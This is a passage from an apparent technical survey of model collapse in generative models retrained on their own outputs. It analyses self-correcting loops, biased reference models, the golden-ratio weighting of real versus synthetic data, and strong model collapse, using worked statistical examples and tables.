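|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 4.7 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
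| 3 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Under the sharper bound, the loop without correction already contracts faster than the original theorem guarantees with a correction of strength γ = 1. The apparent gain in the noise term from that correction also shrinks from nearly two thirds to about a fifth.

Even the sharper limit on λ is stricter than it needs to be. With a single parameter, A and C are just two negative numbers. Writing k for their ratio C/A, the equation for d′ gives an exact rate of

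λk / ((1+λk)(1+γ)).

This is below 1/(1+γ) for every finite λ, regardless of how well the family fits. With several parameters, the same expression applies to each eigenvalue k of A⁻¹C, all of which are nonnegative. The total error may rise for a few rounds if the parameters have very different scales, but it eventually decays to zero. So with unlimited samples and a good enough start, the uncorrected loop is stable at every finite synthetic-to-real ratio.

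Correction is essential for stability only when the loop contains no real data. As λ grows without limit, the uncorrected rate approaches 1, so errors never shrink and each round's noise adds to the last. A Gaussian collapses in this situation. The corrected rate approaches 1/(1+γ), so with γ = 1 errors still halve in every round. The original theorem excludes this case because its condition on λ fails at much smaller values.

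Experiments with image models are less clear-cut. Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 without any correction, and it remained stable at every λ they tried up to 1, although their theorem guarantees stability only for λ below one half. On small images of faces, retraining was stable only for λ below 0.5, and FID could drift upward at λ = 1, although the faces still looked about as good as those from a model retrained on real images. The agreement with the theorem's limit is probably a coincidence, because the faces may have suffered from finite samples, imperfect optimisation or errors in the sampler, none of which the limit describes. Bertrand and colleagues proved that their condition is sufficient but left open whether it is necessary.

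Gillman and colleagues also conjecture that correction lets the loop start from a worse first model and use more synthetic data, citing their experiments on human motion as evidence. The claim about synthetic data now looks right but less important, since the ideal loop tolerates any finite amount without correction. The claim about the first model is harder to assess. In the Gaussian mean example, the error shrinks at the same rate from any starting point, with or without correction. But in a neural network the likelihood can have many peaks, and fine-tuning may settle on a poor one near the starting point even if all the corrected samples come from p_best.

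### Using the answer as the reference

A more basic difficulty is that p_best is the model the procedure is trying to find. A developer who could sample from it would have no reason to run the loop. The theorem reflects this. Its bound always improves as γ increases, so the best choice is to discard the current model's samples and use only the reference. A trade-off appears only when the reference has its own errors, which strong correction would pass on to the model.

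If the model family contains the target, drawing from p_best is the same as collecting new real data. With unlimited samples, the corrected loop with λ = 0.4 and γ = 1 is then identical to an uncorrected loop whose training set is six sevenths real. Gillman and colleagues count fresh real data as a special case of correction, but it is the only case their theorem covers when the fit is perfect. The result therefore confirms the earlier finding that fresh real data help, and it gives an exact rate. It does not show that a developer can get the same benefit from imperfect knowledge of the target.

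The guarantee also covers only models that start near θ*, and the proof does not specify how near. Turgeman and Tirer make the same point about the uncorrected theorem. The curvature assumption is also hard for neural networks to satisfy. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the output unchanged. The likelihood is flat along such a direction, so no positive c exists. These flat directions matter less if one measures the error between distributions instead of between parameters. Ferbach and colleagues do this, proving that the KL divergence from the best model shrinks by the square of the rate in each round, but their proof still assumes the same curvature.

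Later work has mostly kept these assumptions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) adopts similar ones to study several models that train on each other's curated output. It states that a more complete treatment should include error bounds for finite samples. It also leaves open how far the stable point of a loop with several interacting models lies from the best model trained only on real data.

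Gillman and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require an ideal corrector. The main limitation they state is that the method can help only where some correction function exists. In their experiments, this function was automatic and easy to compute. For handwritten digits, they built one from clusters of the training images, and for human motion, they used an imitation model that other researchers had trained. Neither corrector draws samples from p_best, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

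## How strong the correction should be when the reference is imperfect

In practice, any reference model has errors, and strong correction passes them on to the retrained model. In the simple case of estimating a mean, one can calculate when correction stops helping.

### A reference with the wrong mean

Suppose the target has an unknown mean and a known variance σ², and the developer keeps the same n real points, with average x̄, in every round. Each round adds λn synthetic points from the corrected distribution. On average, a share γ/(1+γ) of these comes from a reference whose mean r is off by b, and the rest comes from the current model, whose mean is m. The new model's mean is the average of all (1+λ)n points:

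m′ = (x̄ + λ(m + γr)/(1+γ)) / (1+λ) + noise.

The old mean m enters with the coefficient k = λ/((1+λ)(1+γ)), as it did with an ideal reference. Because k is below 1, the influence of the first model dies away. Leaving out the noise and setting m′ = m gives the long-run estimate

A·x̄ + (1−A)·r, where A = (1+γ)/(1+γ+λγ).

The loop ends up at a weighted average of the real-data estimate and the reference. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the reference supplies a quarter of each training set but gets a third of the weight in that average, because the current model's samples also reflect reference samples from earlier rounds.

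The synthetic points are a random sample, so each round also adds noise with variance (λ/(1+λ))²·σ²/(λn). A fraction k of this noise survives into the next round, which multiplies its variance by k². Over many rounds the noise variance adds up to 1/(1−k²) times that of a single round. The expected squared error of the long-run estimate is therefore

A²σ²/n + (1−A)²b² + (λ/(1+λ))²·σ²/(λn)/(1−k²).

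The three terms are the sampling error of the real points, the squared bias from the reference, and the noise from resampling. The table gives their sum in thousandths for n = 100, σ = 1 and λ = 1.

| | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Uncorrected retraining | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| γ = 0.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
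| γ = 1 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 17.1 |
| γ = 3 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| γ without limit | 5.6 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 27.5 |

With a bias of 0.05 or 0.1, stronger correction is always better. At 0.2, a correction of strength γ = 1 works better than uncorrected retraining but worse than using the real data alone, and full correction is worse than both. A developer who compared correction only with uncorrected retraining would count γ = 1 as a success here, although discarding the synthetic samples would have worked better. At 0.3, even γ = 0.5 is worse than no correction.

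*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* concludes that any amount of correction beats none when the reference is ideal. With a biased reference, this holds only for small amounts. When the correction strength γ is small, the benefit grows in proportion to γ and the squared bias in proportion to γ², so some strength above zero always improves on uncorrected retraining. But the improvement may be negligible. With b = 1, the best strength is about 0.01, which lowers the error by about 1 percent.

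### How much bias is too much

The natural unit for the bias b is the standard error of x̄, which is σ/√n, or 0.1 in the table. If b is k standard errors, every term in the formula is proportional to σ²/n, so the comparison between methods depends only on k, λ and γ.

Full correction is best when the squared bias b² is at most σ²/(λn), the sampling variance of one synthetic batch's average. With λ = 1, the limit on the bias is one standard error. When the bias is between one and about 1.6 standard errors, a finite strength is best and still gives a lower error than the real data alone. When the bias is larger, no strength improves on the real data alone. At b = 0.2, for example, the loop's lowest error is 10.9, at γ ≈ 0.4.

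A reference with a fixed bias can therefore become harmful as the amount of real data grows. Mixing can be useful up to a bias of about 0.16σ with 100 real points, but only up to about 0.016σ with 10,000. Drawing more samples from the reference does not help, since they all share its bias. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives an error bound with the same property for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of many small updates. If the synthetic share stays fixed while the dataset grows, the other terms in the bound can vanish, but a "drift" term caused by the mismatch between real and synthetic data remains.

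Resampling causes much of the trouble at b = 0.2. If the developer knew the size of the bias and could average x̄ and r directly, the best weight for the reference would be

(σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²),

which is 0.2 in this case. The error would be 8.0, clearly better than the real data alone. The loop gives the reference the same weight when γ is one third, but its error is 10.9 because resampling adds 2.9. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) also finds plain pooling wasteful in a related problem, where each round's data include samples centred on the previous estimate. It shows that the average of all the data is not, in general, the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance.

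Ignoring the bias can increase error even without resampling. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) considers combining an unbiased survey estimate that has a variance of 0.0025 with an estimate from generated answers that has a variance of 0.0001 but a bias of 0.10. The best weight for the generated estimate is 0.20. Weighting by variance alone would give it 0.96 and make the squared error almost four times that of the survey alone.

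### The amount of synthetic data matters too

The reference's long-run weight, λγ/(1+γ+λγ), grows with the synthetic-to-real ratio λ as well as with γ. If λ = 10 and γ = 0.1, only 9 percent of the corrected samples come from the reference, but its long-run weight is 48 percent. In a loop with no real data, any positive γ eventually moves the model's mean to the reference's, just as retraining on verified samples leads to the verifier's estimate. The correction strength then affects only how fast this happens and how much noise remains.

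A developer can also limit the bias by using fewer synthetic points. Under full correction, the squared error is

σ²/(n(1+λ)) + (λ/(1+λ))²b².

With a bias of b = 0.2, using one reference sample for every seven real points gives an error of 9.4, which is lower than the error from the real data alone. Using equal numbers of reference samples and real points gives an error of 15.0. When b exceeds about 0.7 standard errors, increasing λ first lowers the error and then raises it, and the rise is steeper when the bias is larger.

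*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) reports this U-shaped pattern in medical images. The researchers trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real brain scans, supplemented with images from a diffusion model trained on other scans from the same source. As they raised the synthetic-to-real ratio from 0.25 to 8, the validation loss first fell and then rose, whereas adding real scans kept lowering it. When they left more noise in the synthetic images, the U became sharper. The experiment had no retraining loop, so its closest counterpart in the mean example is full correction.

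They recommend using one to two synthetic examples per real one. They also give a formula for the best ratio, but its result depends on pixel scaling. It gave 1.96 with raw colour values, close to the observed optimum of 2, but 0.12 with normalised images, so the U shape is more trustworthy than any particular ratio.

### Choosing a strength without knowing the bias

All these rules require knowing b, but a developer who knew b exactly could subtract it. The developer can observe only the gap between the reference's mean and x̄, which combines the bias with the sampling error of x̄. With b = 0.2, a standard test at the 5 percent level would detect the bias only about half the time. So the test can easily miss a bias large enough to rule out any gain over the real data.

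Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, compare three ways to combine an unbiased estimate with a more precise one of unknown bias. Weighting the two by precision works well if the bias is small, but the error grows without limit as the bias increases. The second method tests whether the estimates differ and, if they do, uses only the unbiased one. This protects against large biases but performs poorly for moderate ones. Lin, Bickel and Ding recommend the third, soft-thresholding, which moves the unbiased estimate toward the more precise one but caps how far it moves.

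The cap keeps the error bounded, though the bound can be high. If the reference's own sampling error is negligible and the cap is 1.96 standard errors, the default used by Lin and colleagues, an unbiased reference reduces the squared error to about 1 percent of that from the real data alone. A reference that is far off raises it to 4.8 times the real-data error. With a cap of one standard error, the squared error is 15 percent of the real-data error when the reference is unbiased and twice the real-data error when it is far off. The choice of cap depends on how much the developer trusts the reference. Lin and colleagues combine the estimates directly, so a retraining loop would add resampling noise to these errors.

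A generative model has many features to get right, and mixing corrects them all with the same strength. Suppose ten independent means are each estimated as in the table, with a reference that is correct for nine and off by 0.6 for the tenth. With γ = 1, the error falls from 10.0 to 7.1 for each of the nine but rises to 47.1 for the tenth. The average is 11.1, which is worse than using the real data alone. A developer who could tell which mean the reference had wrong would do better by correcting only the other nine.

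### When the reference has seen the same data

The formula assumes that the reference is independent of the real sample. If the developer fits the reference to N other points from the target, it has no systematic bias, but its mean is off by a random amount whose average square is σ²/N, which replaces b² in the formula. Full correction is then best whenever N is at least λn. With N = n = 100 and λ = 1, full correction gives an error of 7.5. But if the developer has access to those other 100 points, pooling them with the real sample gives an error of 5.0 without any loop.

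If the reference is fitted to the same n points instead, its mean is x̄. The long-run estimate is then an average of x̄ with itself, so correction can remove only some of the resampling noise. The error falls from 13.3 without correction to 12.7 with γ = 1 and 12.5 with full correction, but stays above the 10.0 from the real data alone. Any systematic bias in the fitting procedure would increase the error further.

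Partial overlap falls between these cases. When the two estimates are correlated, Lin and colleagues first remove from the biased estimate the part that is predictable from the unbiased one. If the reference's mean is the average of N points that include all n real ones, this leaves the average of the other N − n points, so the shared points should count only once. The formula in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* accounts for overlap through the covariance between the two estimates, which the developer would also have to estimate.

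The calculation for the table also ignores that a mixture of two distributions with different means is slightly wider than either. With γ = 1 and b = 0.3, the variance of the corrected samples is only about 1 percent higher than σ². The difference would matter more if the reference were very inaccurate and the model also had to learn the variance.

### A bias that shrinks over time

So far the bias has been constant, but developers can improve their sources. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) studies a loop in which the reference is newly collected data that are biased at first, for example because some groups are missing, and become more representative over time. Each round adds samples to a growing pool, with a fixed share α of them newly collected and the rest synthetic.

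If the bias never changes, the model converges to the biased distribution. If the bias shrinks like t^(−q) over rounds t, the distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p,q,α)), apart from a logarithmic factor in borderline cases. Here p is the exponent for the same kind of model trained on clean data, whose error falls like n^(−p) with n samples. The smallest of the three exponents sets the guaranteed rate, so with α = 0.1, making the bias decay faster than t^(−0.1) does not improve that rate.

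This happens because the pool keeps old mistakes, and the model copies them into new synthetic samples. Suppose only the first batch is biased, all batches are the same size, and the model learns the pool perfectly. Round t then multiplies the remaining bias by 1 − α/t. With α = 0.1, about 52 percent of the original bias remains after 1,000 rounds, even though every newly collected example after the first batch is unbiased. With α = 0.5, about 4 percent remains.

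If the developer instead discards the old pool each round, the bias is multiplied by 1 − α each time. With α = 0.1, less than 10 percent remains after 22 rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data protects a loop from random errors, but it also makes systematic errors fade much more slowly. Past errors also fade quickly in the table's loop because it replaces its synthetic samples every round. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, only a quarter of a past error remains after each round, so the model would closely follow a slowly improving reference.

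Wang and colleagues test the theory on a mixture of two Gaussians, contaminated by a third Gaussian whose share in round t is 0.2(t+5)^(−q). They add 50 newly collected points per round for 2,000 rounds, and the observed rates broadly match the predictions. Their experiments with neural networks cover only unbiased data. A diffusion model retrained on 300 images of handwritten digits per round kept improving when some of the images were real, and a language model of 125 million parameters kept improving over 50 rounds when only a tenth of the text was real. The theorem does not directly cover maximum-likelihood training, which most language models use.

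### Mixing in a fixed reference while users select

Other work mixes a fixed reference into each round to counteract selection by users. The model generates K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the chosen samples and samples from the reference. Without selection, the loop would converge to the reference. Selection shifts the model toward users' preferences in every round, so it settles between the reference and those preferences.

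Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the loop converges to a unique distribution if the reference's share of the training data exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. Equivalently, γ, the ratio of reference to synthetic data, must exceed K − 1. With two candidates, this means a share of more than half. Without a reference, only the best-liked outputs survive, so a tiny change in taste can change which outputs those are. Small changes in taste have only small effects when the reference's share is large enough.

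Zhao and colleagues allow the reference to be the initial model. This can stabilise the loop but adds no new information about the target. In the mean example, using the initial model is the same as using a reference fitted to the same data, which never gave a lower error than the real data alone.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where users' tastes also drift toward whatever the model produces. It proves that the model and the tastes converge together to a unique equilibrium if the synthetic share is small enough. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with users who initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds when there was no reference data. When nine tenths of the training data came from a reference with equal numbers of each class, the classes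 stayed nearly balanced. The outcome was similar with users who initially preferred cats.

The theorem does not explain this stability. At the preference strength used in the experiments, its condition holds only for synthetic shares below one in ten billion, but the experiments used shares of 10 percent or more. Even if users had no preferences, the condition would require a share below one sixth, although the loop would then converge for any share below one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the range is conservative.

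A model can also converge to the wrong distribution. For example, the diffusion models that Khelifa and colleagues analysed converge to blurred copies of the target. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a balanced reference that supplied half the training data guaranteed each class about 5 percent of the output. Frogs, horses, ships and trucks ended up at 5.9 to 7.7 percent instead of 10.

Wei and colleagues therefore ask which reference would keep these four classes above 8 percent at the lowest cost, assuming that images of these classes are the most expensive to collect. The reference they calculated kept all four above that level at a synthetic share of 67 percent. It cost a third less than a balanced reference with a synthetic share of 20 percent, which also met the goal. An unbalanced reference can thus offset users' preferences. But the constraints imply that the four protected classes make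 up about 97 percent of this reference. It guarantees their minimum shares, while the shares of the other six classes depend almost entirely on the model and its users.

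## How much weight real data should get

Newly collected real data have no systematic error, unlike a biased reference model. They have only sampling noise, which differs from round to round, so using them as the reference does not bias the retraining loop. But real batches are often small, and a model fitted to a small batch alone is noisy. Samples from the previous model carry information from earlier real batches, so giving them some of the weight can reduce this noise.

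### The golden ratio

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies a loop in which the developer collects a new real batch each round, draws a synthetic batch from the current model and discards both after retraining. The real batch gets a total weight of w and the synthetic batch gets 1 − w.

Take the simplest case, a mean estimated from n real and n synthetic points per round, with known variance σ². The new model's mean is

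m′ = w·(real average) + (1−w)·(synthetic average).

Let V be the expected squared error of the model's mean, as a multiple of σ²/n, the error of the current real batch alone. The real average has an error of 1 on this scale. The synthetic average inherits the old model's error V and adds sampling noise of its own, which brings it to V + 1. The two errors are independent, so after one round

V′ = w² + (1−w)²(V + 1).

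Setting V′ = V gives the long-run error

V = (w² + (1−w)²) / (1 − (1−w)²).

At w = 1, the developer ignores the synthetic data and V is 1. V is also 1 at w = 1/3 and grows without limit as w approaches zero, so synthetic data help only when w is between 1/3 and 1. Equal weights give V = 0.667. V is lowest, at 0.618, when w is also 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

The golden ratio arises from the best way to average two independent unbiased estimates, which is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. With variances of 1 for the real average and V + 1 for the synthetic one, the real average gets a weight of (V+1)/(V+2), and the variance of the combined estimate is the same number. In the long run V must therefore satisfy V = (V+1)/(V+2), or V² + V = 1, whose positive solution is (√5−1)/2, about 0.618. If the developer starts from a model trained on one real batch and picks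 the best weight in every round, the weights are 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, all ratios of Fibonacci numbers. Using 0.618 from the start raises the error after one round only from 0.667 to 0.674, and the difference soon disappears.

The exact weight is not critical. Anything between 0.5 and 0.75 gives an error of at most 0.667, within 8 percent of the best.

He et al. prove that the same formula holds in large samples for Gaussian covariances, for linear, logistic and Poisson regression, and for estimating a whole distribution from observed frequencies. In simulations with 100 real and 100 synthetic points per round, error was lowest at a weight of about 0.62 in every case. They also ran the loop on census records of adults' incomes, treating a logistic regression fitted to the full dataset as the correct answer, and error was again lowest near 0.618.

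With small samples, the estimated covariance can have an infinite expected squared error even when the estimated mean has a finite one. With 100 synthetic points per round, this happens if w is below about 0.01. As in the simplest collapse, a few runs with enormous variances dominate the average.

### Unequal batches

Suppose each round has λ synthetic points for every real one. The sampling noise of the synthetic average is then 1/λ instead of 1, and the long-run error becomes

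V = (w² + (1−w)²/λ) / (1 − (1−w)²).

The best weight is

w* = (√(1+4λ) − 1) / (2λ),

and the error at this weight is again equal to the weight itself. Synthetic data help whenever w exceeds 1/(1+2λ). Pooling all the points without distinguishing them amounts to a weight of 1/(1+λ), which always passes this threshold but is always below w*.

| Synthetic points per real point, λ | Smallest useful w | Best w, and error at that weight | w under pooling | Error under pooling |
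|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.916 | 0.91 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.618 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.270 | 0.09 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.502 |

Pooling is nearly optimal when there are few synthetic points, but it loses most of the benefit when there are many, because its error never falls below one half while the error at the best weight falls toward zero. Each real point should count 1/w* times as much as a synthetic one, which is 1.6 times at λ = 1 and about 10 times at λ = 100. As the amount of synthetic data grows, the total weight on real data should therefore fall, even though each real point should count for more.

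### What the golden ratio improves on

All these errors are relative to training on the current real batch alone. A developer who kept the previous real batch could average the two and get an error of 0.5, which is lower than the golden-ratio loop reaches. To match ten saved real batches, the loop needs 90 synthetic points per real point. Synthetic data do not help here when compared with the stricter baseline of training on every real example collected so far. They only recover part of the accuracy lost by deleting the old data.

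He et al. accept this and argue that deletion is often unavoidable. They cite California's privacy law, under which users can ask a platform to keep their information only for a limited time. They add that their framework matters most when the developer also lacks useful summaries of past data. When the task is to estimate a mean, the old model's mean is already a useful summary. The developer can take a weighted average of it and the mean of the new real data, which removes the resampling noise. If the weight on the new batch is 1/2 in the first round of retraining, 1/3 in the second and so on, the result is exactly the average of all the real batches. Nobody has an equally simple way to average a neural network with a new dataset, so sampling from the old model is more reasonable when it is a neural network.

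A constant weight also keeps the error from falling below a certain level, because the influence of old batches keeps shrinking at the same rate. He and colleagues show that if the developer knows the number of rounds, T, in advance and can generate plenty of synthetic data, a smaller constant weight chosen for that T reduces the error to the order of (log T)/T. Keeping all the real data would reduce it to the order of 1/T.

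### Pooled data without labels

Developers can apply the best weight only if they can tell real examples from synthetic ones. *From Collapse to Improvement* analyses the case where they cannot, for a very simple language model that predicts the next token after a given context from the frequencies in its training set. Each of the n training examples is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the current model.

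Let R_t be the expected squared error after round t, added up over all tokens, and let R₀ be the error of the first model, which trains on n real examples. Then exactly

R_t = R₀ + ((n−1)/n)(1−α)² R_{t−1}.

The factor (1−α)² arises because the current model supplies only a share 1 − α of the distribution the next model learns from, so only that share of its error carries over. The factor (n−1)/n is a small correction that arises because a model that has drifted from the target is on average more concentrated on a few tokens, and samples from a concentrated distribution are slightly less noisy.

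Over many rounds the error settles at

R₀ / (1 − ((n−1)/n)(1−α)²).

With n = 100, the error is 1.33 times R₀ when half the data are real, 5.0 times when a tenth are, and 100 times when none are. The last figure is the error of a model that always produces the same token.

This result agrees with that of He and colleagues, but the two use different baselines. They find that synthetic data lower the error to two thirds at equal shares, whereas here the error rises by a third and later models are never better than the first. *From Collapse to Improvement* compares a pool of n examples, half of them real, with n real examples. He and colleagues compare a pool of n real and n synthetic examples with the n real ones alone. Their pool contains 2n examples, and training on 2n real examples would give half the error of training on n. Raising that half by a third gives two thirds of the error from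 n real examples, as He and colleagues find. The results also agree at every other real share, apart from terms that vanish in large samples. Synthetic data therefore raise the error when they replace real data and lower it when they are added to a fixed amount of real data, provided that new real data keep arriving.

If the pool grows without limit and the real share stays fixed, the error goes to zero. But the pool has to grow quickly at first. With a real share of a tenth, the second model is better than the first only if its pool is at least 5.3 times as large. The real share can even shrink toward zero if the pool grows fast enough. For example, a share proportional to 1/t still leads to the target if the pool grows like t².

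The paper also reports an experiment with a small GPT-2 model trained on film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity rose sharply when the training text was all synthetic, and stayed roughly level when synthetic text accumulated or the real share declined. It fell when the pool grew and the share of fresh plots stayed fixed. However, the paper gives that share as a quarter in one place and three quarters in another, so this result is hard to compare with the formula.

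### Limits of ordinary loss minimisation

Pooling means weighting every example equally and choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the whole set. It is the standard way to train and is hard to improve on when the data is clean. *Learning from Synthetic Data* shows that it is easier to improve on when earlier models generated some of the data, even if nobody knows which examples they generated.

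For a mean estimated from a growing pool, the paper proves the same rates as Turgeman and Tirer for almost any distribution. The rate is 1/t with enough real data, but only t^(−2α) if the real share α is below one half. The paper also proves that when the plain average is the best estimator for clean data, as it is for a Gaussian, no other weighting of the rounds can beat the 1/t rate. The plain average can be wasteful, most clearly at α = 0, where it ends with 1.64 times the variance of the first, entirely real batch, so the developer would do better to use that batch alone.

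*From Collapse to Improvement* suggests another approach for a developer who knows the real share but not which examples are real. The pool's expected average lies a fraction α of the way from the old model's mean to the target's. The developer can therefore estimate the target's mean as

old mean + (pool average − old mean)/α.

This removes the old model's influence on average, but dividing by the real share magnifies the noise. At a real share of a tenth, the estimate has about ten times the variance of an average of the real examples alone, because we don't know which examples are real. But the sampling errors from different rounds are independent, so averaging these estimates over t rounds gives an error that falls like 1/t at any fixed real share. The slow t^(−2α) rate comes from plain averaging, not from the lack of labels.

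Errors can last longer in classification. *Learning from Synthetic Data* gives an example where a learner must find the point on a line at which the correct label changes from 0 to 1. One input is so rare that the first batch has a substantial chance of missing it, and the learner then has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, the model puts the wrong label on later synthetic examples of that input. A learner that minimises the loss chooses the majority label for the input, so the mistake persists as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones.

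Each synthetic example of that input adds one to the lead of wrong labels over right ones, and each real example subtracts one. If more than half the examples are synthetic, the lead tends to grow, and there is a positive probability that the right labels never catch up. When nine tenths are synthetic, that probability is 0.8. The damage in this example is small because the input makes up only 1/n of the data. The guaranteed long-run error, which more data never removes, is about 0.1/n, or a tenth of a percent with batches of 100.

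Other algorithms do recover. The developer knows what the previous model would have answered, so any label that disagrees with that model must be real. One algorithm in the paper learns from these disagreements, and its error falls roughly as 1/√t for any positive share of real data. A simpler algorithm occasionally releases a classifier that answers at random, so the synthetic labels in the next batch are harmless noise. Its error falls only as t^(−1/4).

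Both algorithms, like the subtraction for means, require the synthetic data to come from one known model. The two classification results also assume that real labels contain no mistakes, and they don't account for the computation required. A web crawl contains the output of many models and plenty of human mistakes, so a label that differs from the prediction of the developer's last model proves little there.

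### More parameters than examples

The golden-ratio weight comes from classical statistics, where the data far outnumber the parameters. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) examines linear regression in this setting. In each round, the model is trained on the same inputs, with labels that are a weighted average of fresh real labels and new synthetic ones. Many sets of coefficients fit such data perfectly, and the method uses the set with the smallest norm.

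The best weight is again 0.618 for a broad range of input distributions, and the variance is multiplied by the same V as in the mean example. The bias doesn't depend on w or the number of rounds. It comes from directions that the inputs leave unobserved, and retraining on the same inputs adds no information about them. Suppose there are twice as many coefficients as examples, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the true coefficients' squared length equals the noise variance. The prediction error is then 1.5 times the noise variance with real labels alone and 1.12 times with a weight of 0.618. Synthetic labels cut the variance by 38 percent, but they cut the total error by only a quarter because the bias stays the same.

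The best weight on real data, w, is different for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, the synthetic labels reflect the shrunken model, and the next fit shrinks the coefficients again. The formula for the long-run bias divides the penalty by w, so giving half the weight to synthetic labels has the same effect on bias as doubling the penalty. Garg and colleagues prove in several settings that the best w lies between 0.5 and 1. It increases with the signal-to-noise ratio, since shrinking a strong signal causes more error, and approaches 1 as the penalty grows.

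These results depend on fresh real labels in each round. If the loop reuses the original real labels, the variance factor becomes 1/(1 − (1−w)²), which is lowest at w = 1. At w = 0.5 it is 1.33, the same one-third increase as in the earlier loop with a fixed real dataset. Garg and colleagues also consider a loop that uses new inputs in each round, gets fresh real labels for only some of them, and pools all the data. They find that collapse is unavoidable in this setting for some ratios of coefficients to examples.

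### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) raise the most serious objection to giving synthetic data substantial weight. They argue that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 1 percent of the data is synthetic, and that reweighting doesn't help unless it removes nearly all the synthetic data.

Their main setting is linear regression with d coefficients. The synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong set of coefficients, and c² is the average squared difference between the labels the two sets would give without noise. If a share 1 − α of a pool of n examples is synthetic, the fitted coefficients end up that fraction of the way from the right ones to the wrong ones. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

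σ²d/n + (1−α)²c².

The first term is sampling error, which vanishes as n grows. The second does not depend on n, so the total error levels off at a floor equal to the second term. With 1 percent synthetic data, d = 100 and c² = σ² = 1, the floor is 0.0001, and sampling error remains the larger term until the pool reaches a million examples. If half the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.25, and sampling error falls to that level at 400 examples.

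Now give the real examples a total weight of w. The synthetic part contributes a bias of (1−w)²c², and minimising the total error gives the synthetic data a weight of

1 − w = (σ²d/n) / (σ²d/n + σ²d/(λn) + c²),

where n now counts only the real examples. With 10,000 of them and the values above, this is about 1 percent even if the supply of synthetic data is unlimited. With a million, it is about 0.01 percent. Dohmatob and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and in their experiment with 10,000 real examples the best weight on synthetic data was close to zero. (The formula printed in their paper for this weight tends to one instead of zero, which contradicts both the accompanying text and the experiment.)

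The golden-ratio result does not conflict with this, because the same formula produces both results under different assumptions about c². Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution deviates from the real one, and they keep that deviation fixed as the real dataset grows. As Garg and colleagues point out, these data do not come from a model fitted in the loop. In the golden-ratio loop, the synthetic data are wrong only because the previous model was fitted to finite samples. That model's squared error is Vσ²/n, which shrinks as fast as the sampling error of the real batch. Substituting this for c², with d = 1 and λ = 1, gives a synthetic weight of 1/(2+V), or 0.382, which leaves 0.618 for the real data. If c² stays fixed as n grows, the synthetic weight goes to zero.

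Dohmatob and colleagues found similar patterns in neural networks. Networks trained on handwritten digits with partly synthetic labels improved more slowly as the dataset grew, then stopped improving, unless the synthetic share was close to zero. For a GPT-2 model trained on simple children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. Based on the theory, they expect this model to plateau eventually, but the experiment did not show it. These tests mixed in data from a fixed generator, so they provide little evidence about a loop whose generator improves.

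### A loop with a lasting bias

Real generators have both kinds of error. Suppose that in the loop for a mean, with equal batches, the sampler also shifts every synthetic point by b, always in the same direction. Each round keeps a share 1 − w of the accumulated shift and of the new one, so the long-run bias is b(1−w)/w. If b is k standard errors of the real average, the long-run error is

V + k²((1−w)/w)².

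| Shift per round, in standard errors | Error at w = 0.618 | Best w | Error at best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With the golden-ratio weight, synthetic data reduce error only if the shift is smaller than one standard error of the real average. This limit tightens as the batches grow, as it did for a biased reference. When the shift is five standard errors, the best possible weight reduces the error by only 3 percent, while using the golden ratio makes it ten times larger than with real data alone. The golden ratio therefore suits small real batches and accurate samplers.

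Diffusion models have a flaw of this kind because stopping sampling early leaves noise in the samples. Khelifa and colleagues use moments to calculate how much this noise damages each feature of the distribution. The first-order moment is the mean, and higher orders capture finer structure. If one round of sampling shrinks the mean by 1 percent, it shrinks a tenth-order moment by about 10 percent. When a tenth of the training data is real, the retraining loop eventually retains 91 percent of the mean but only 49 percent of the tenth-order moment. When half is real, it retains 98 and 83 percent. Fine structure therefore needs more real data than the mean does, so no single real share suits every feature equally well.

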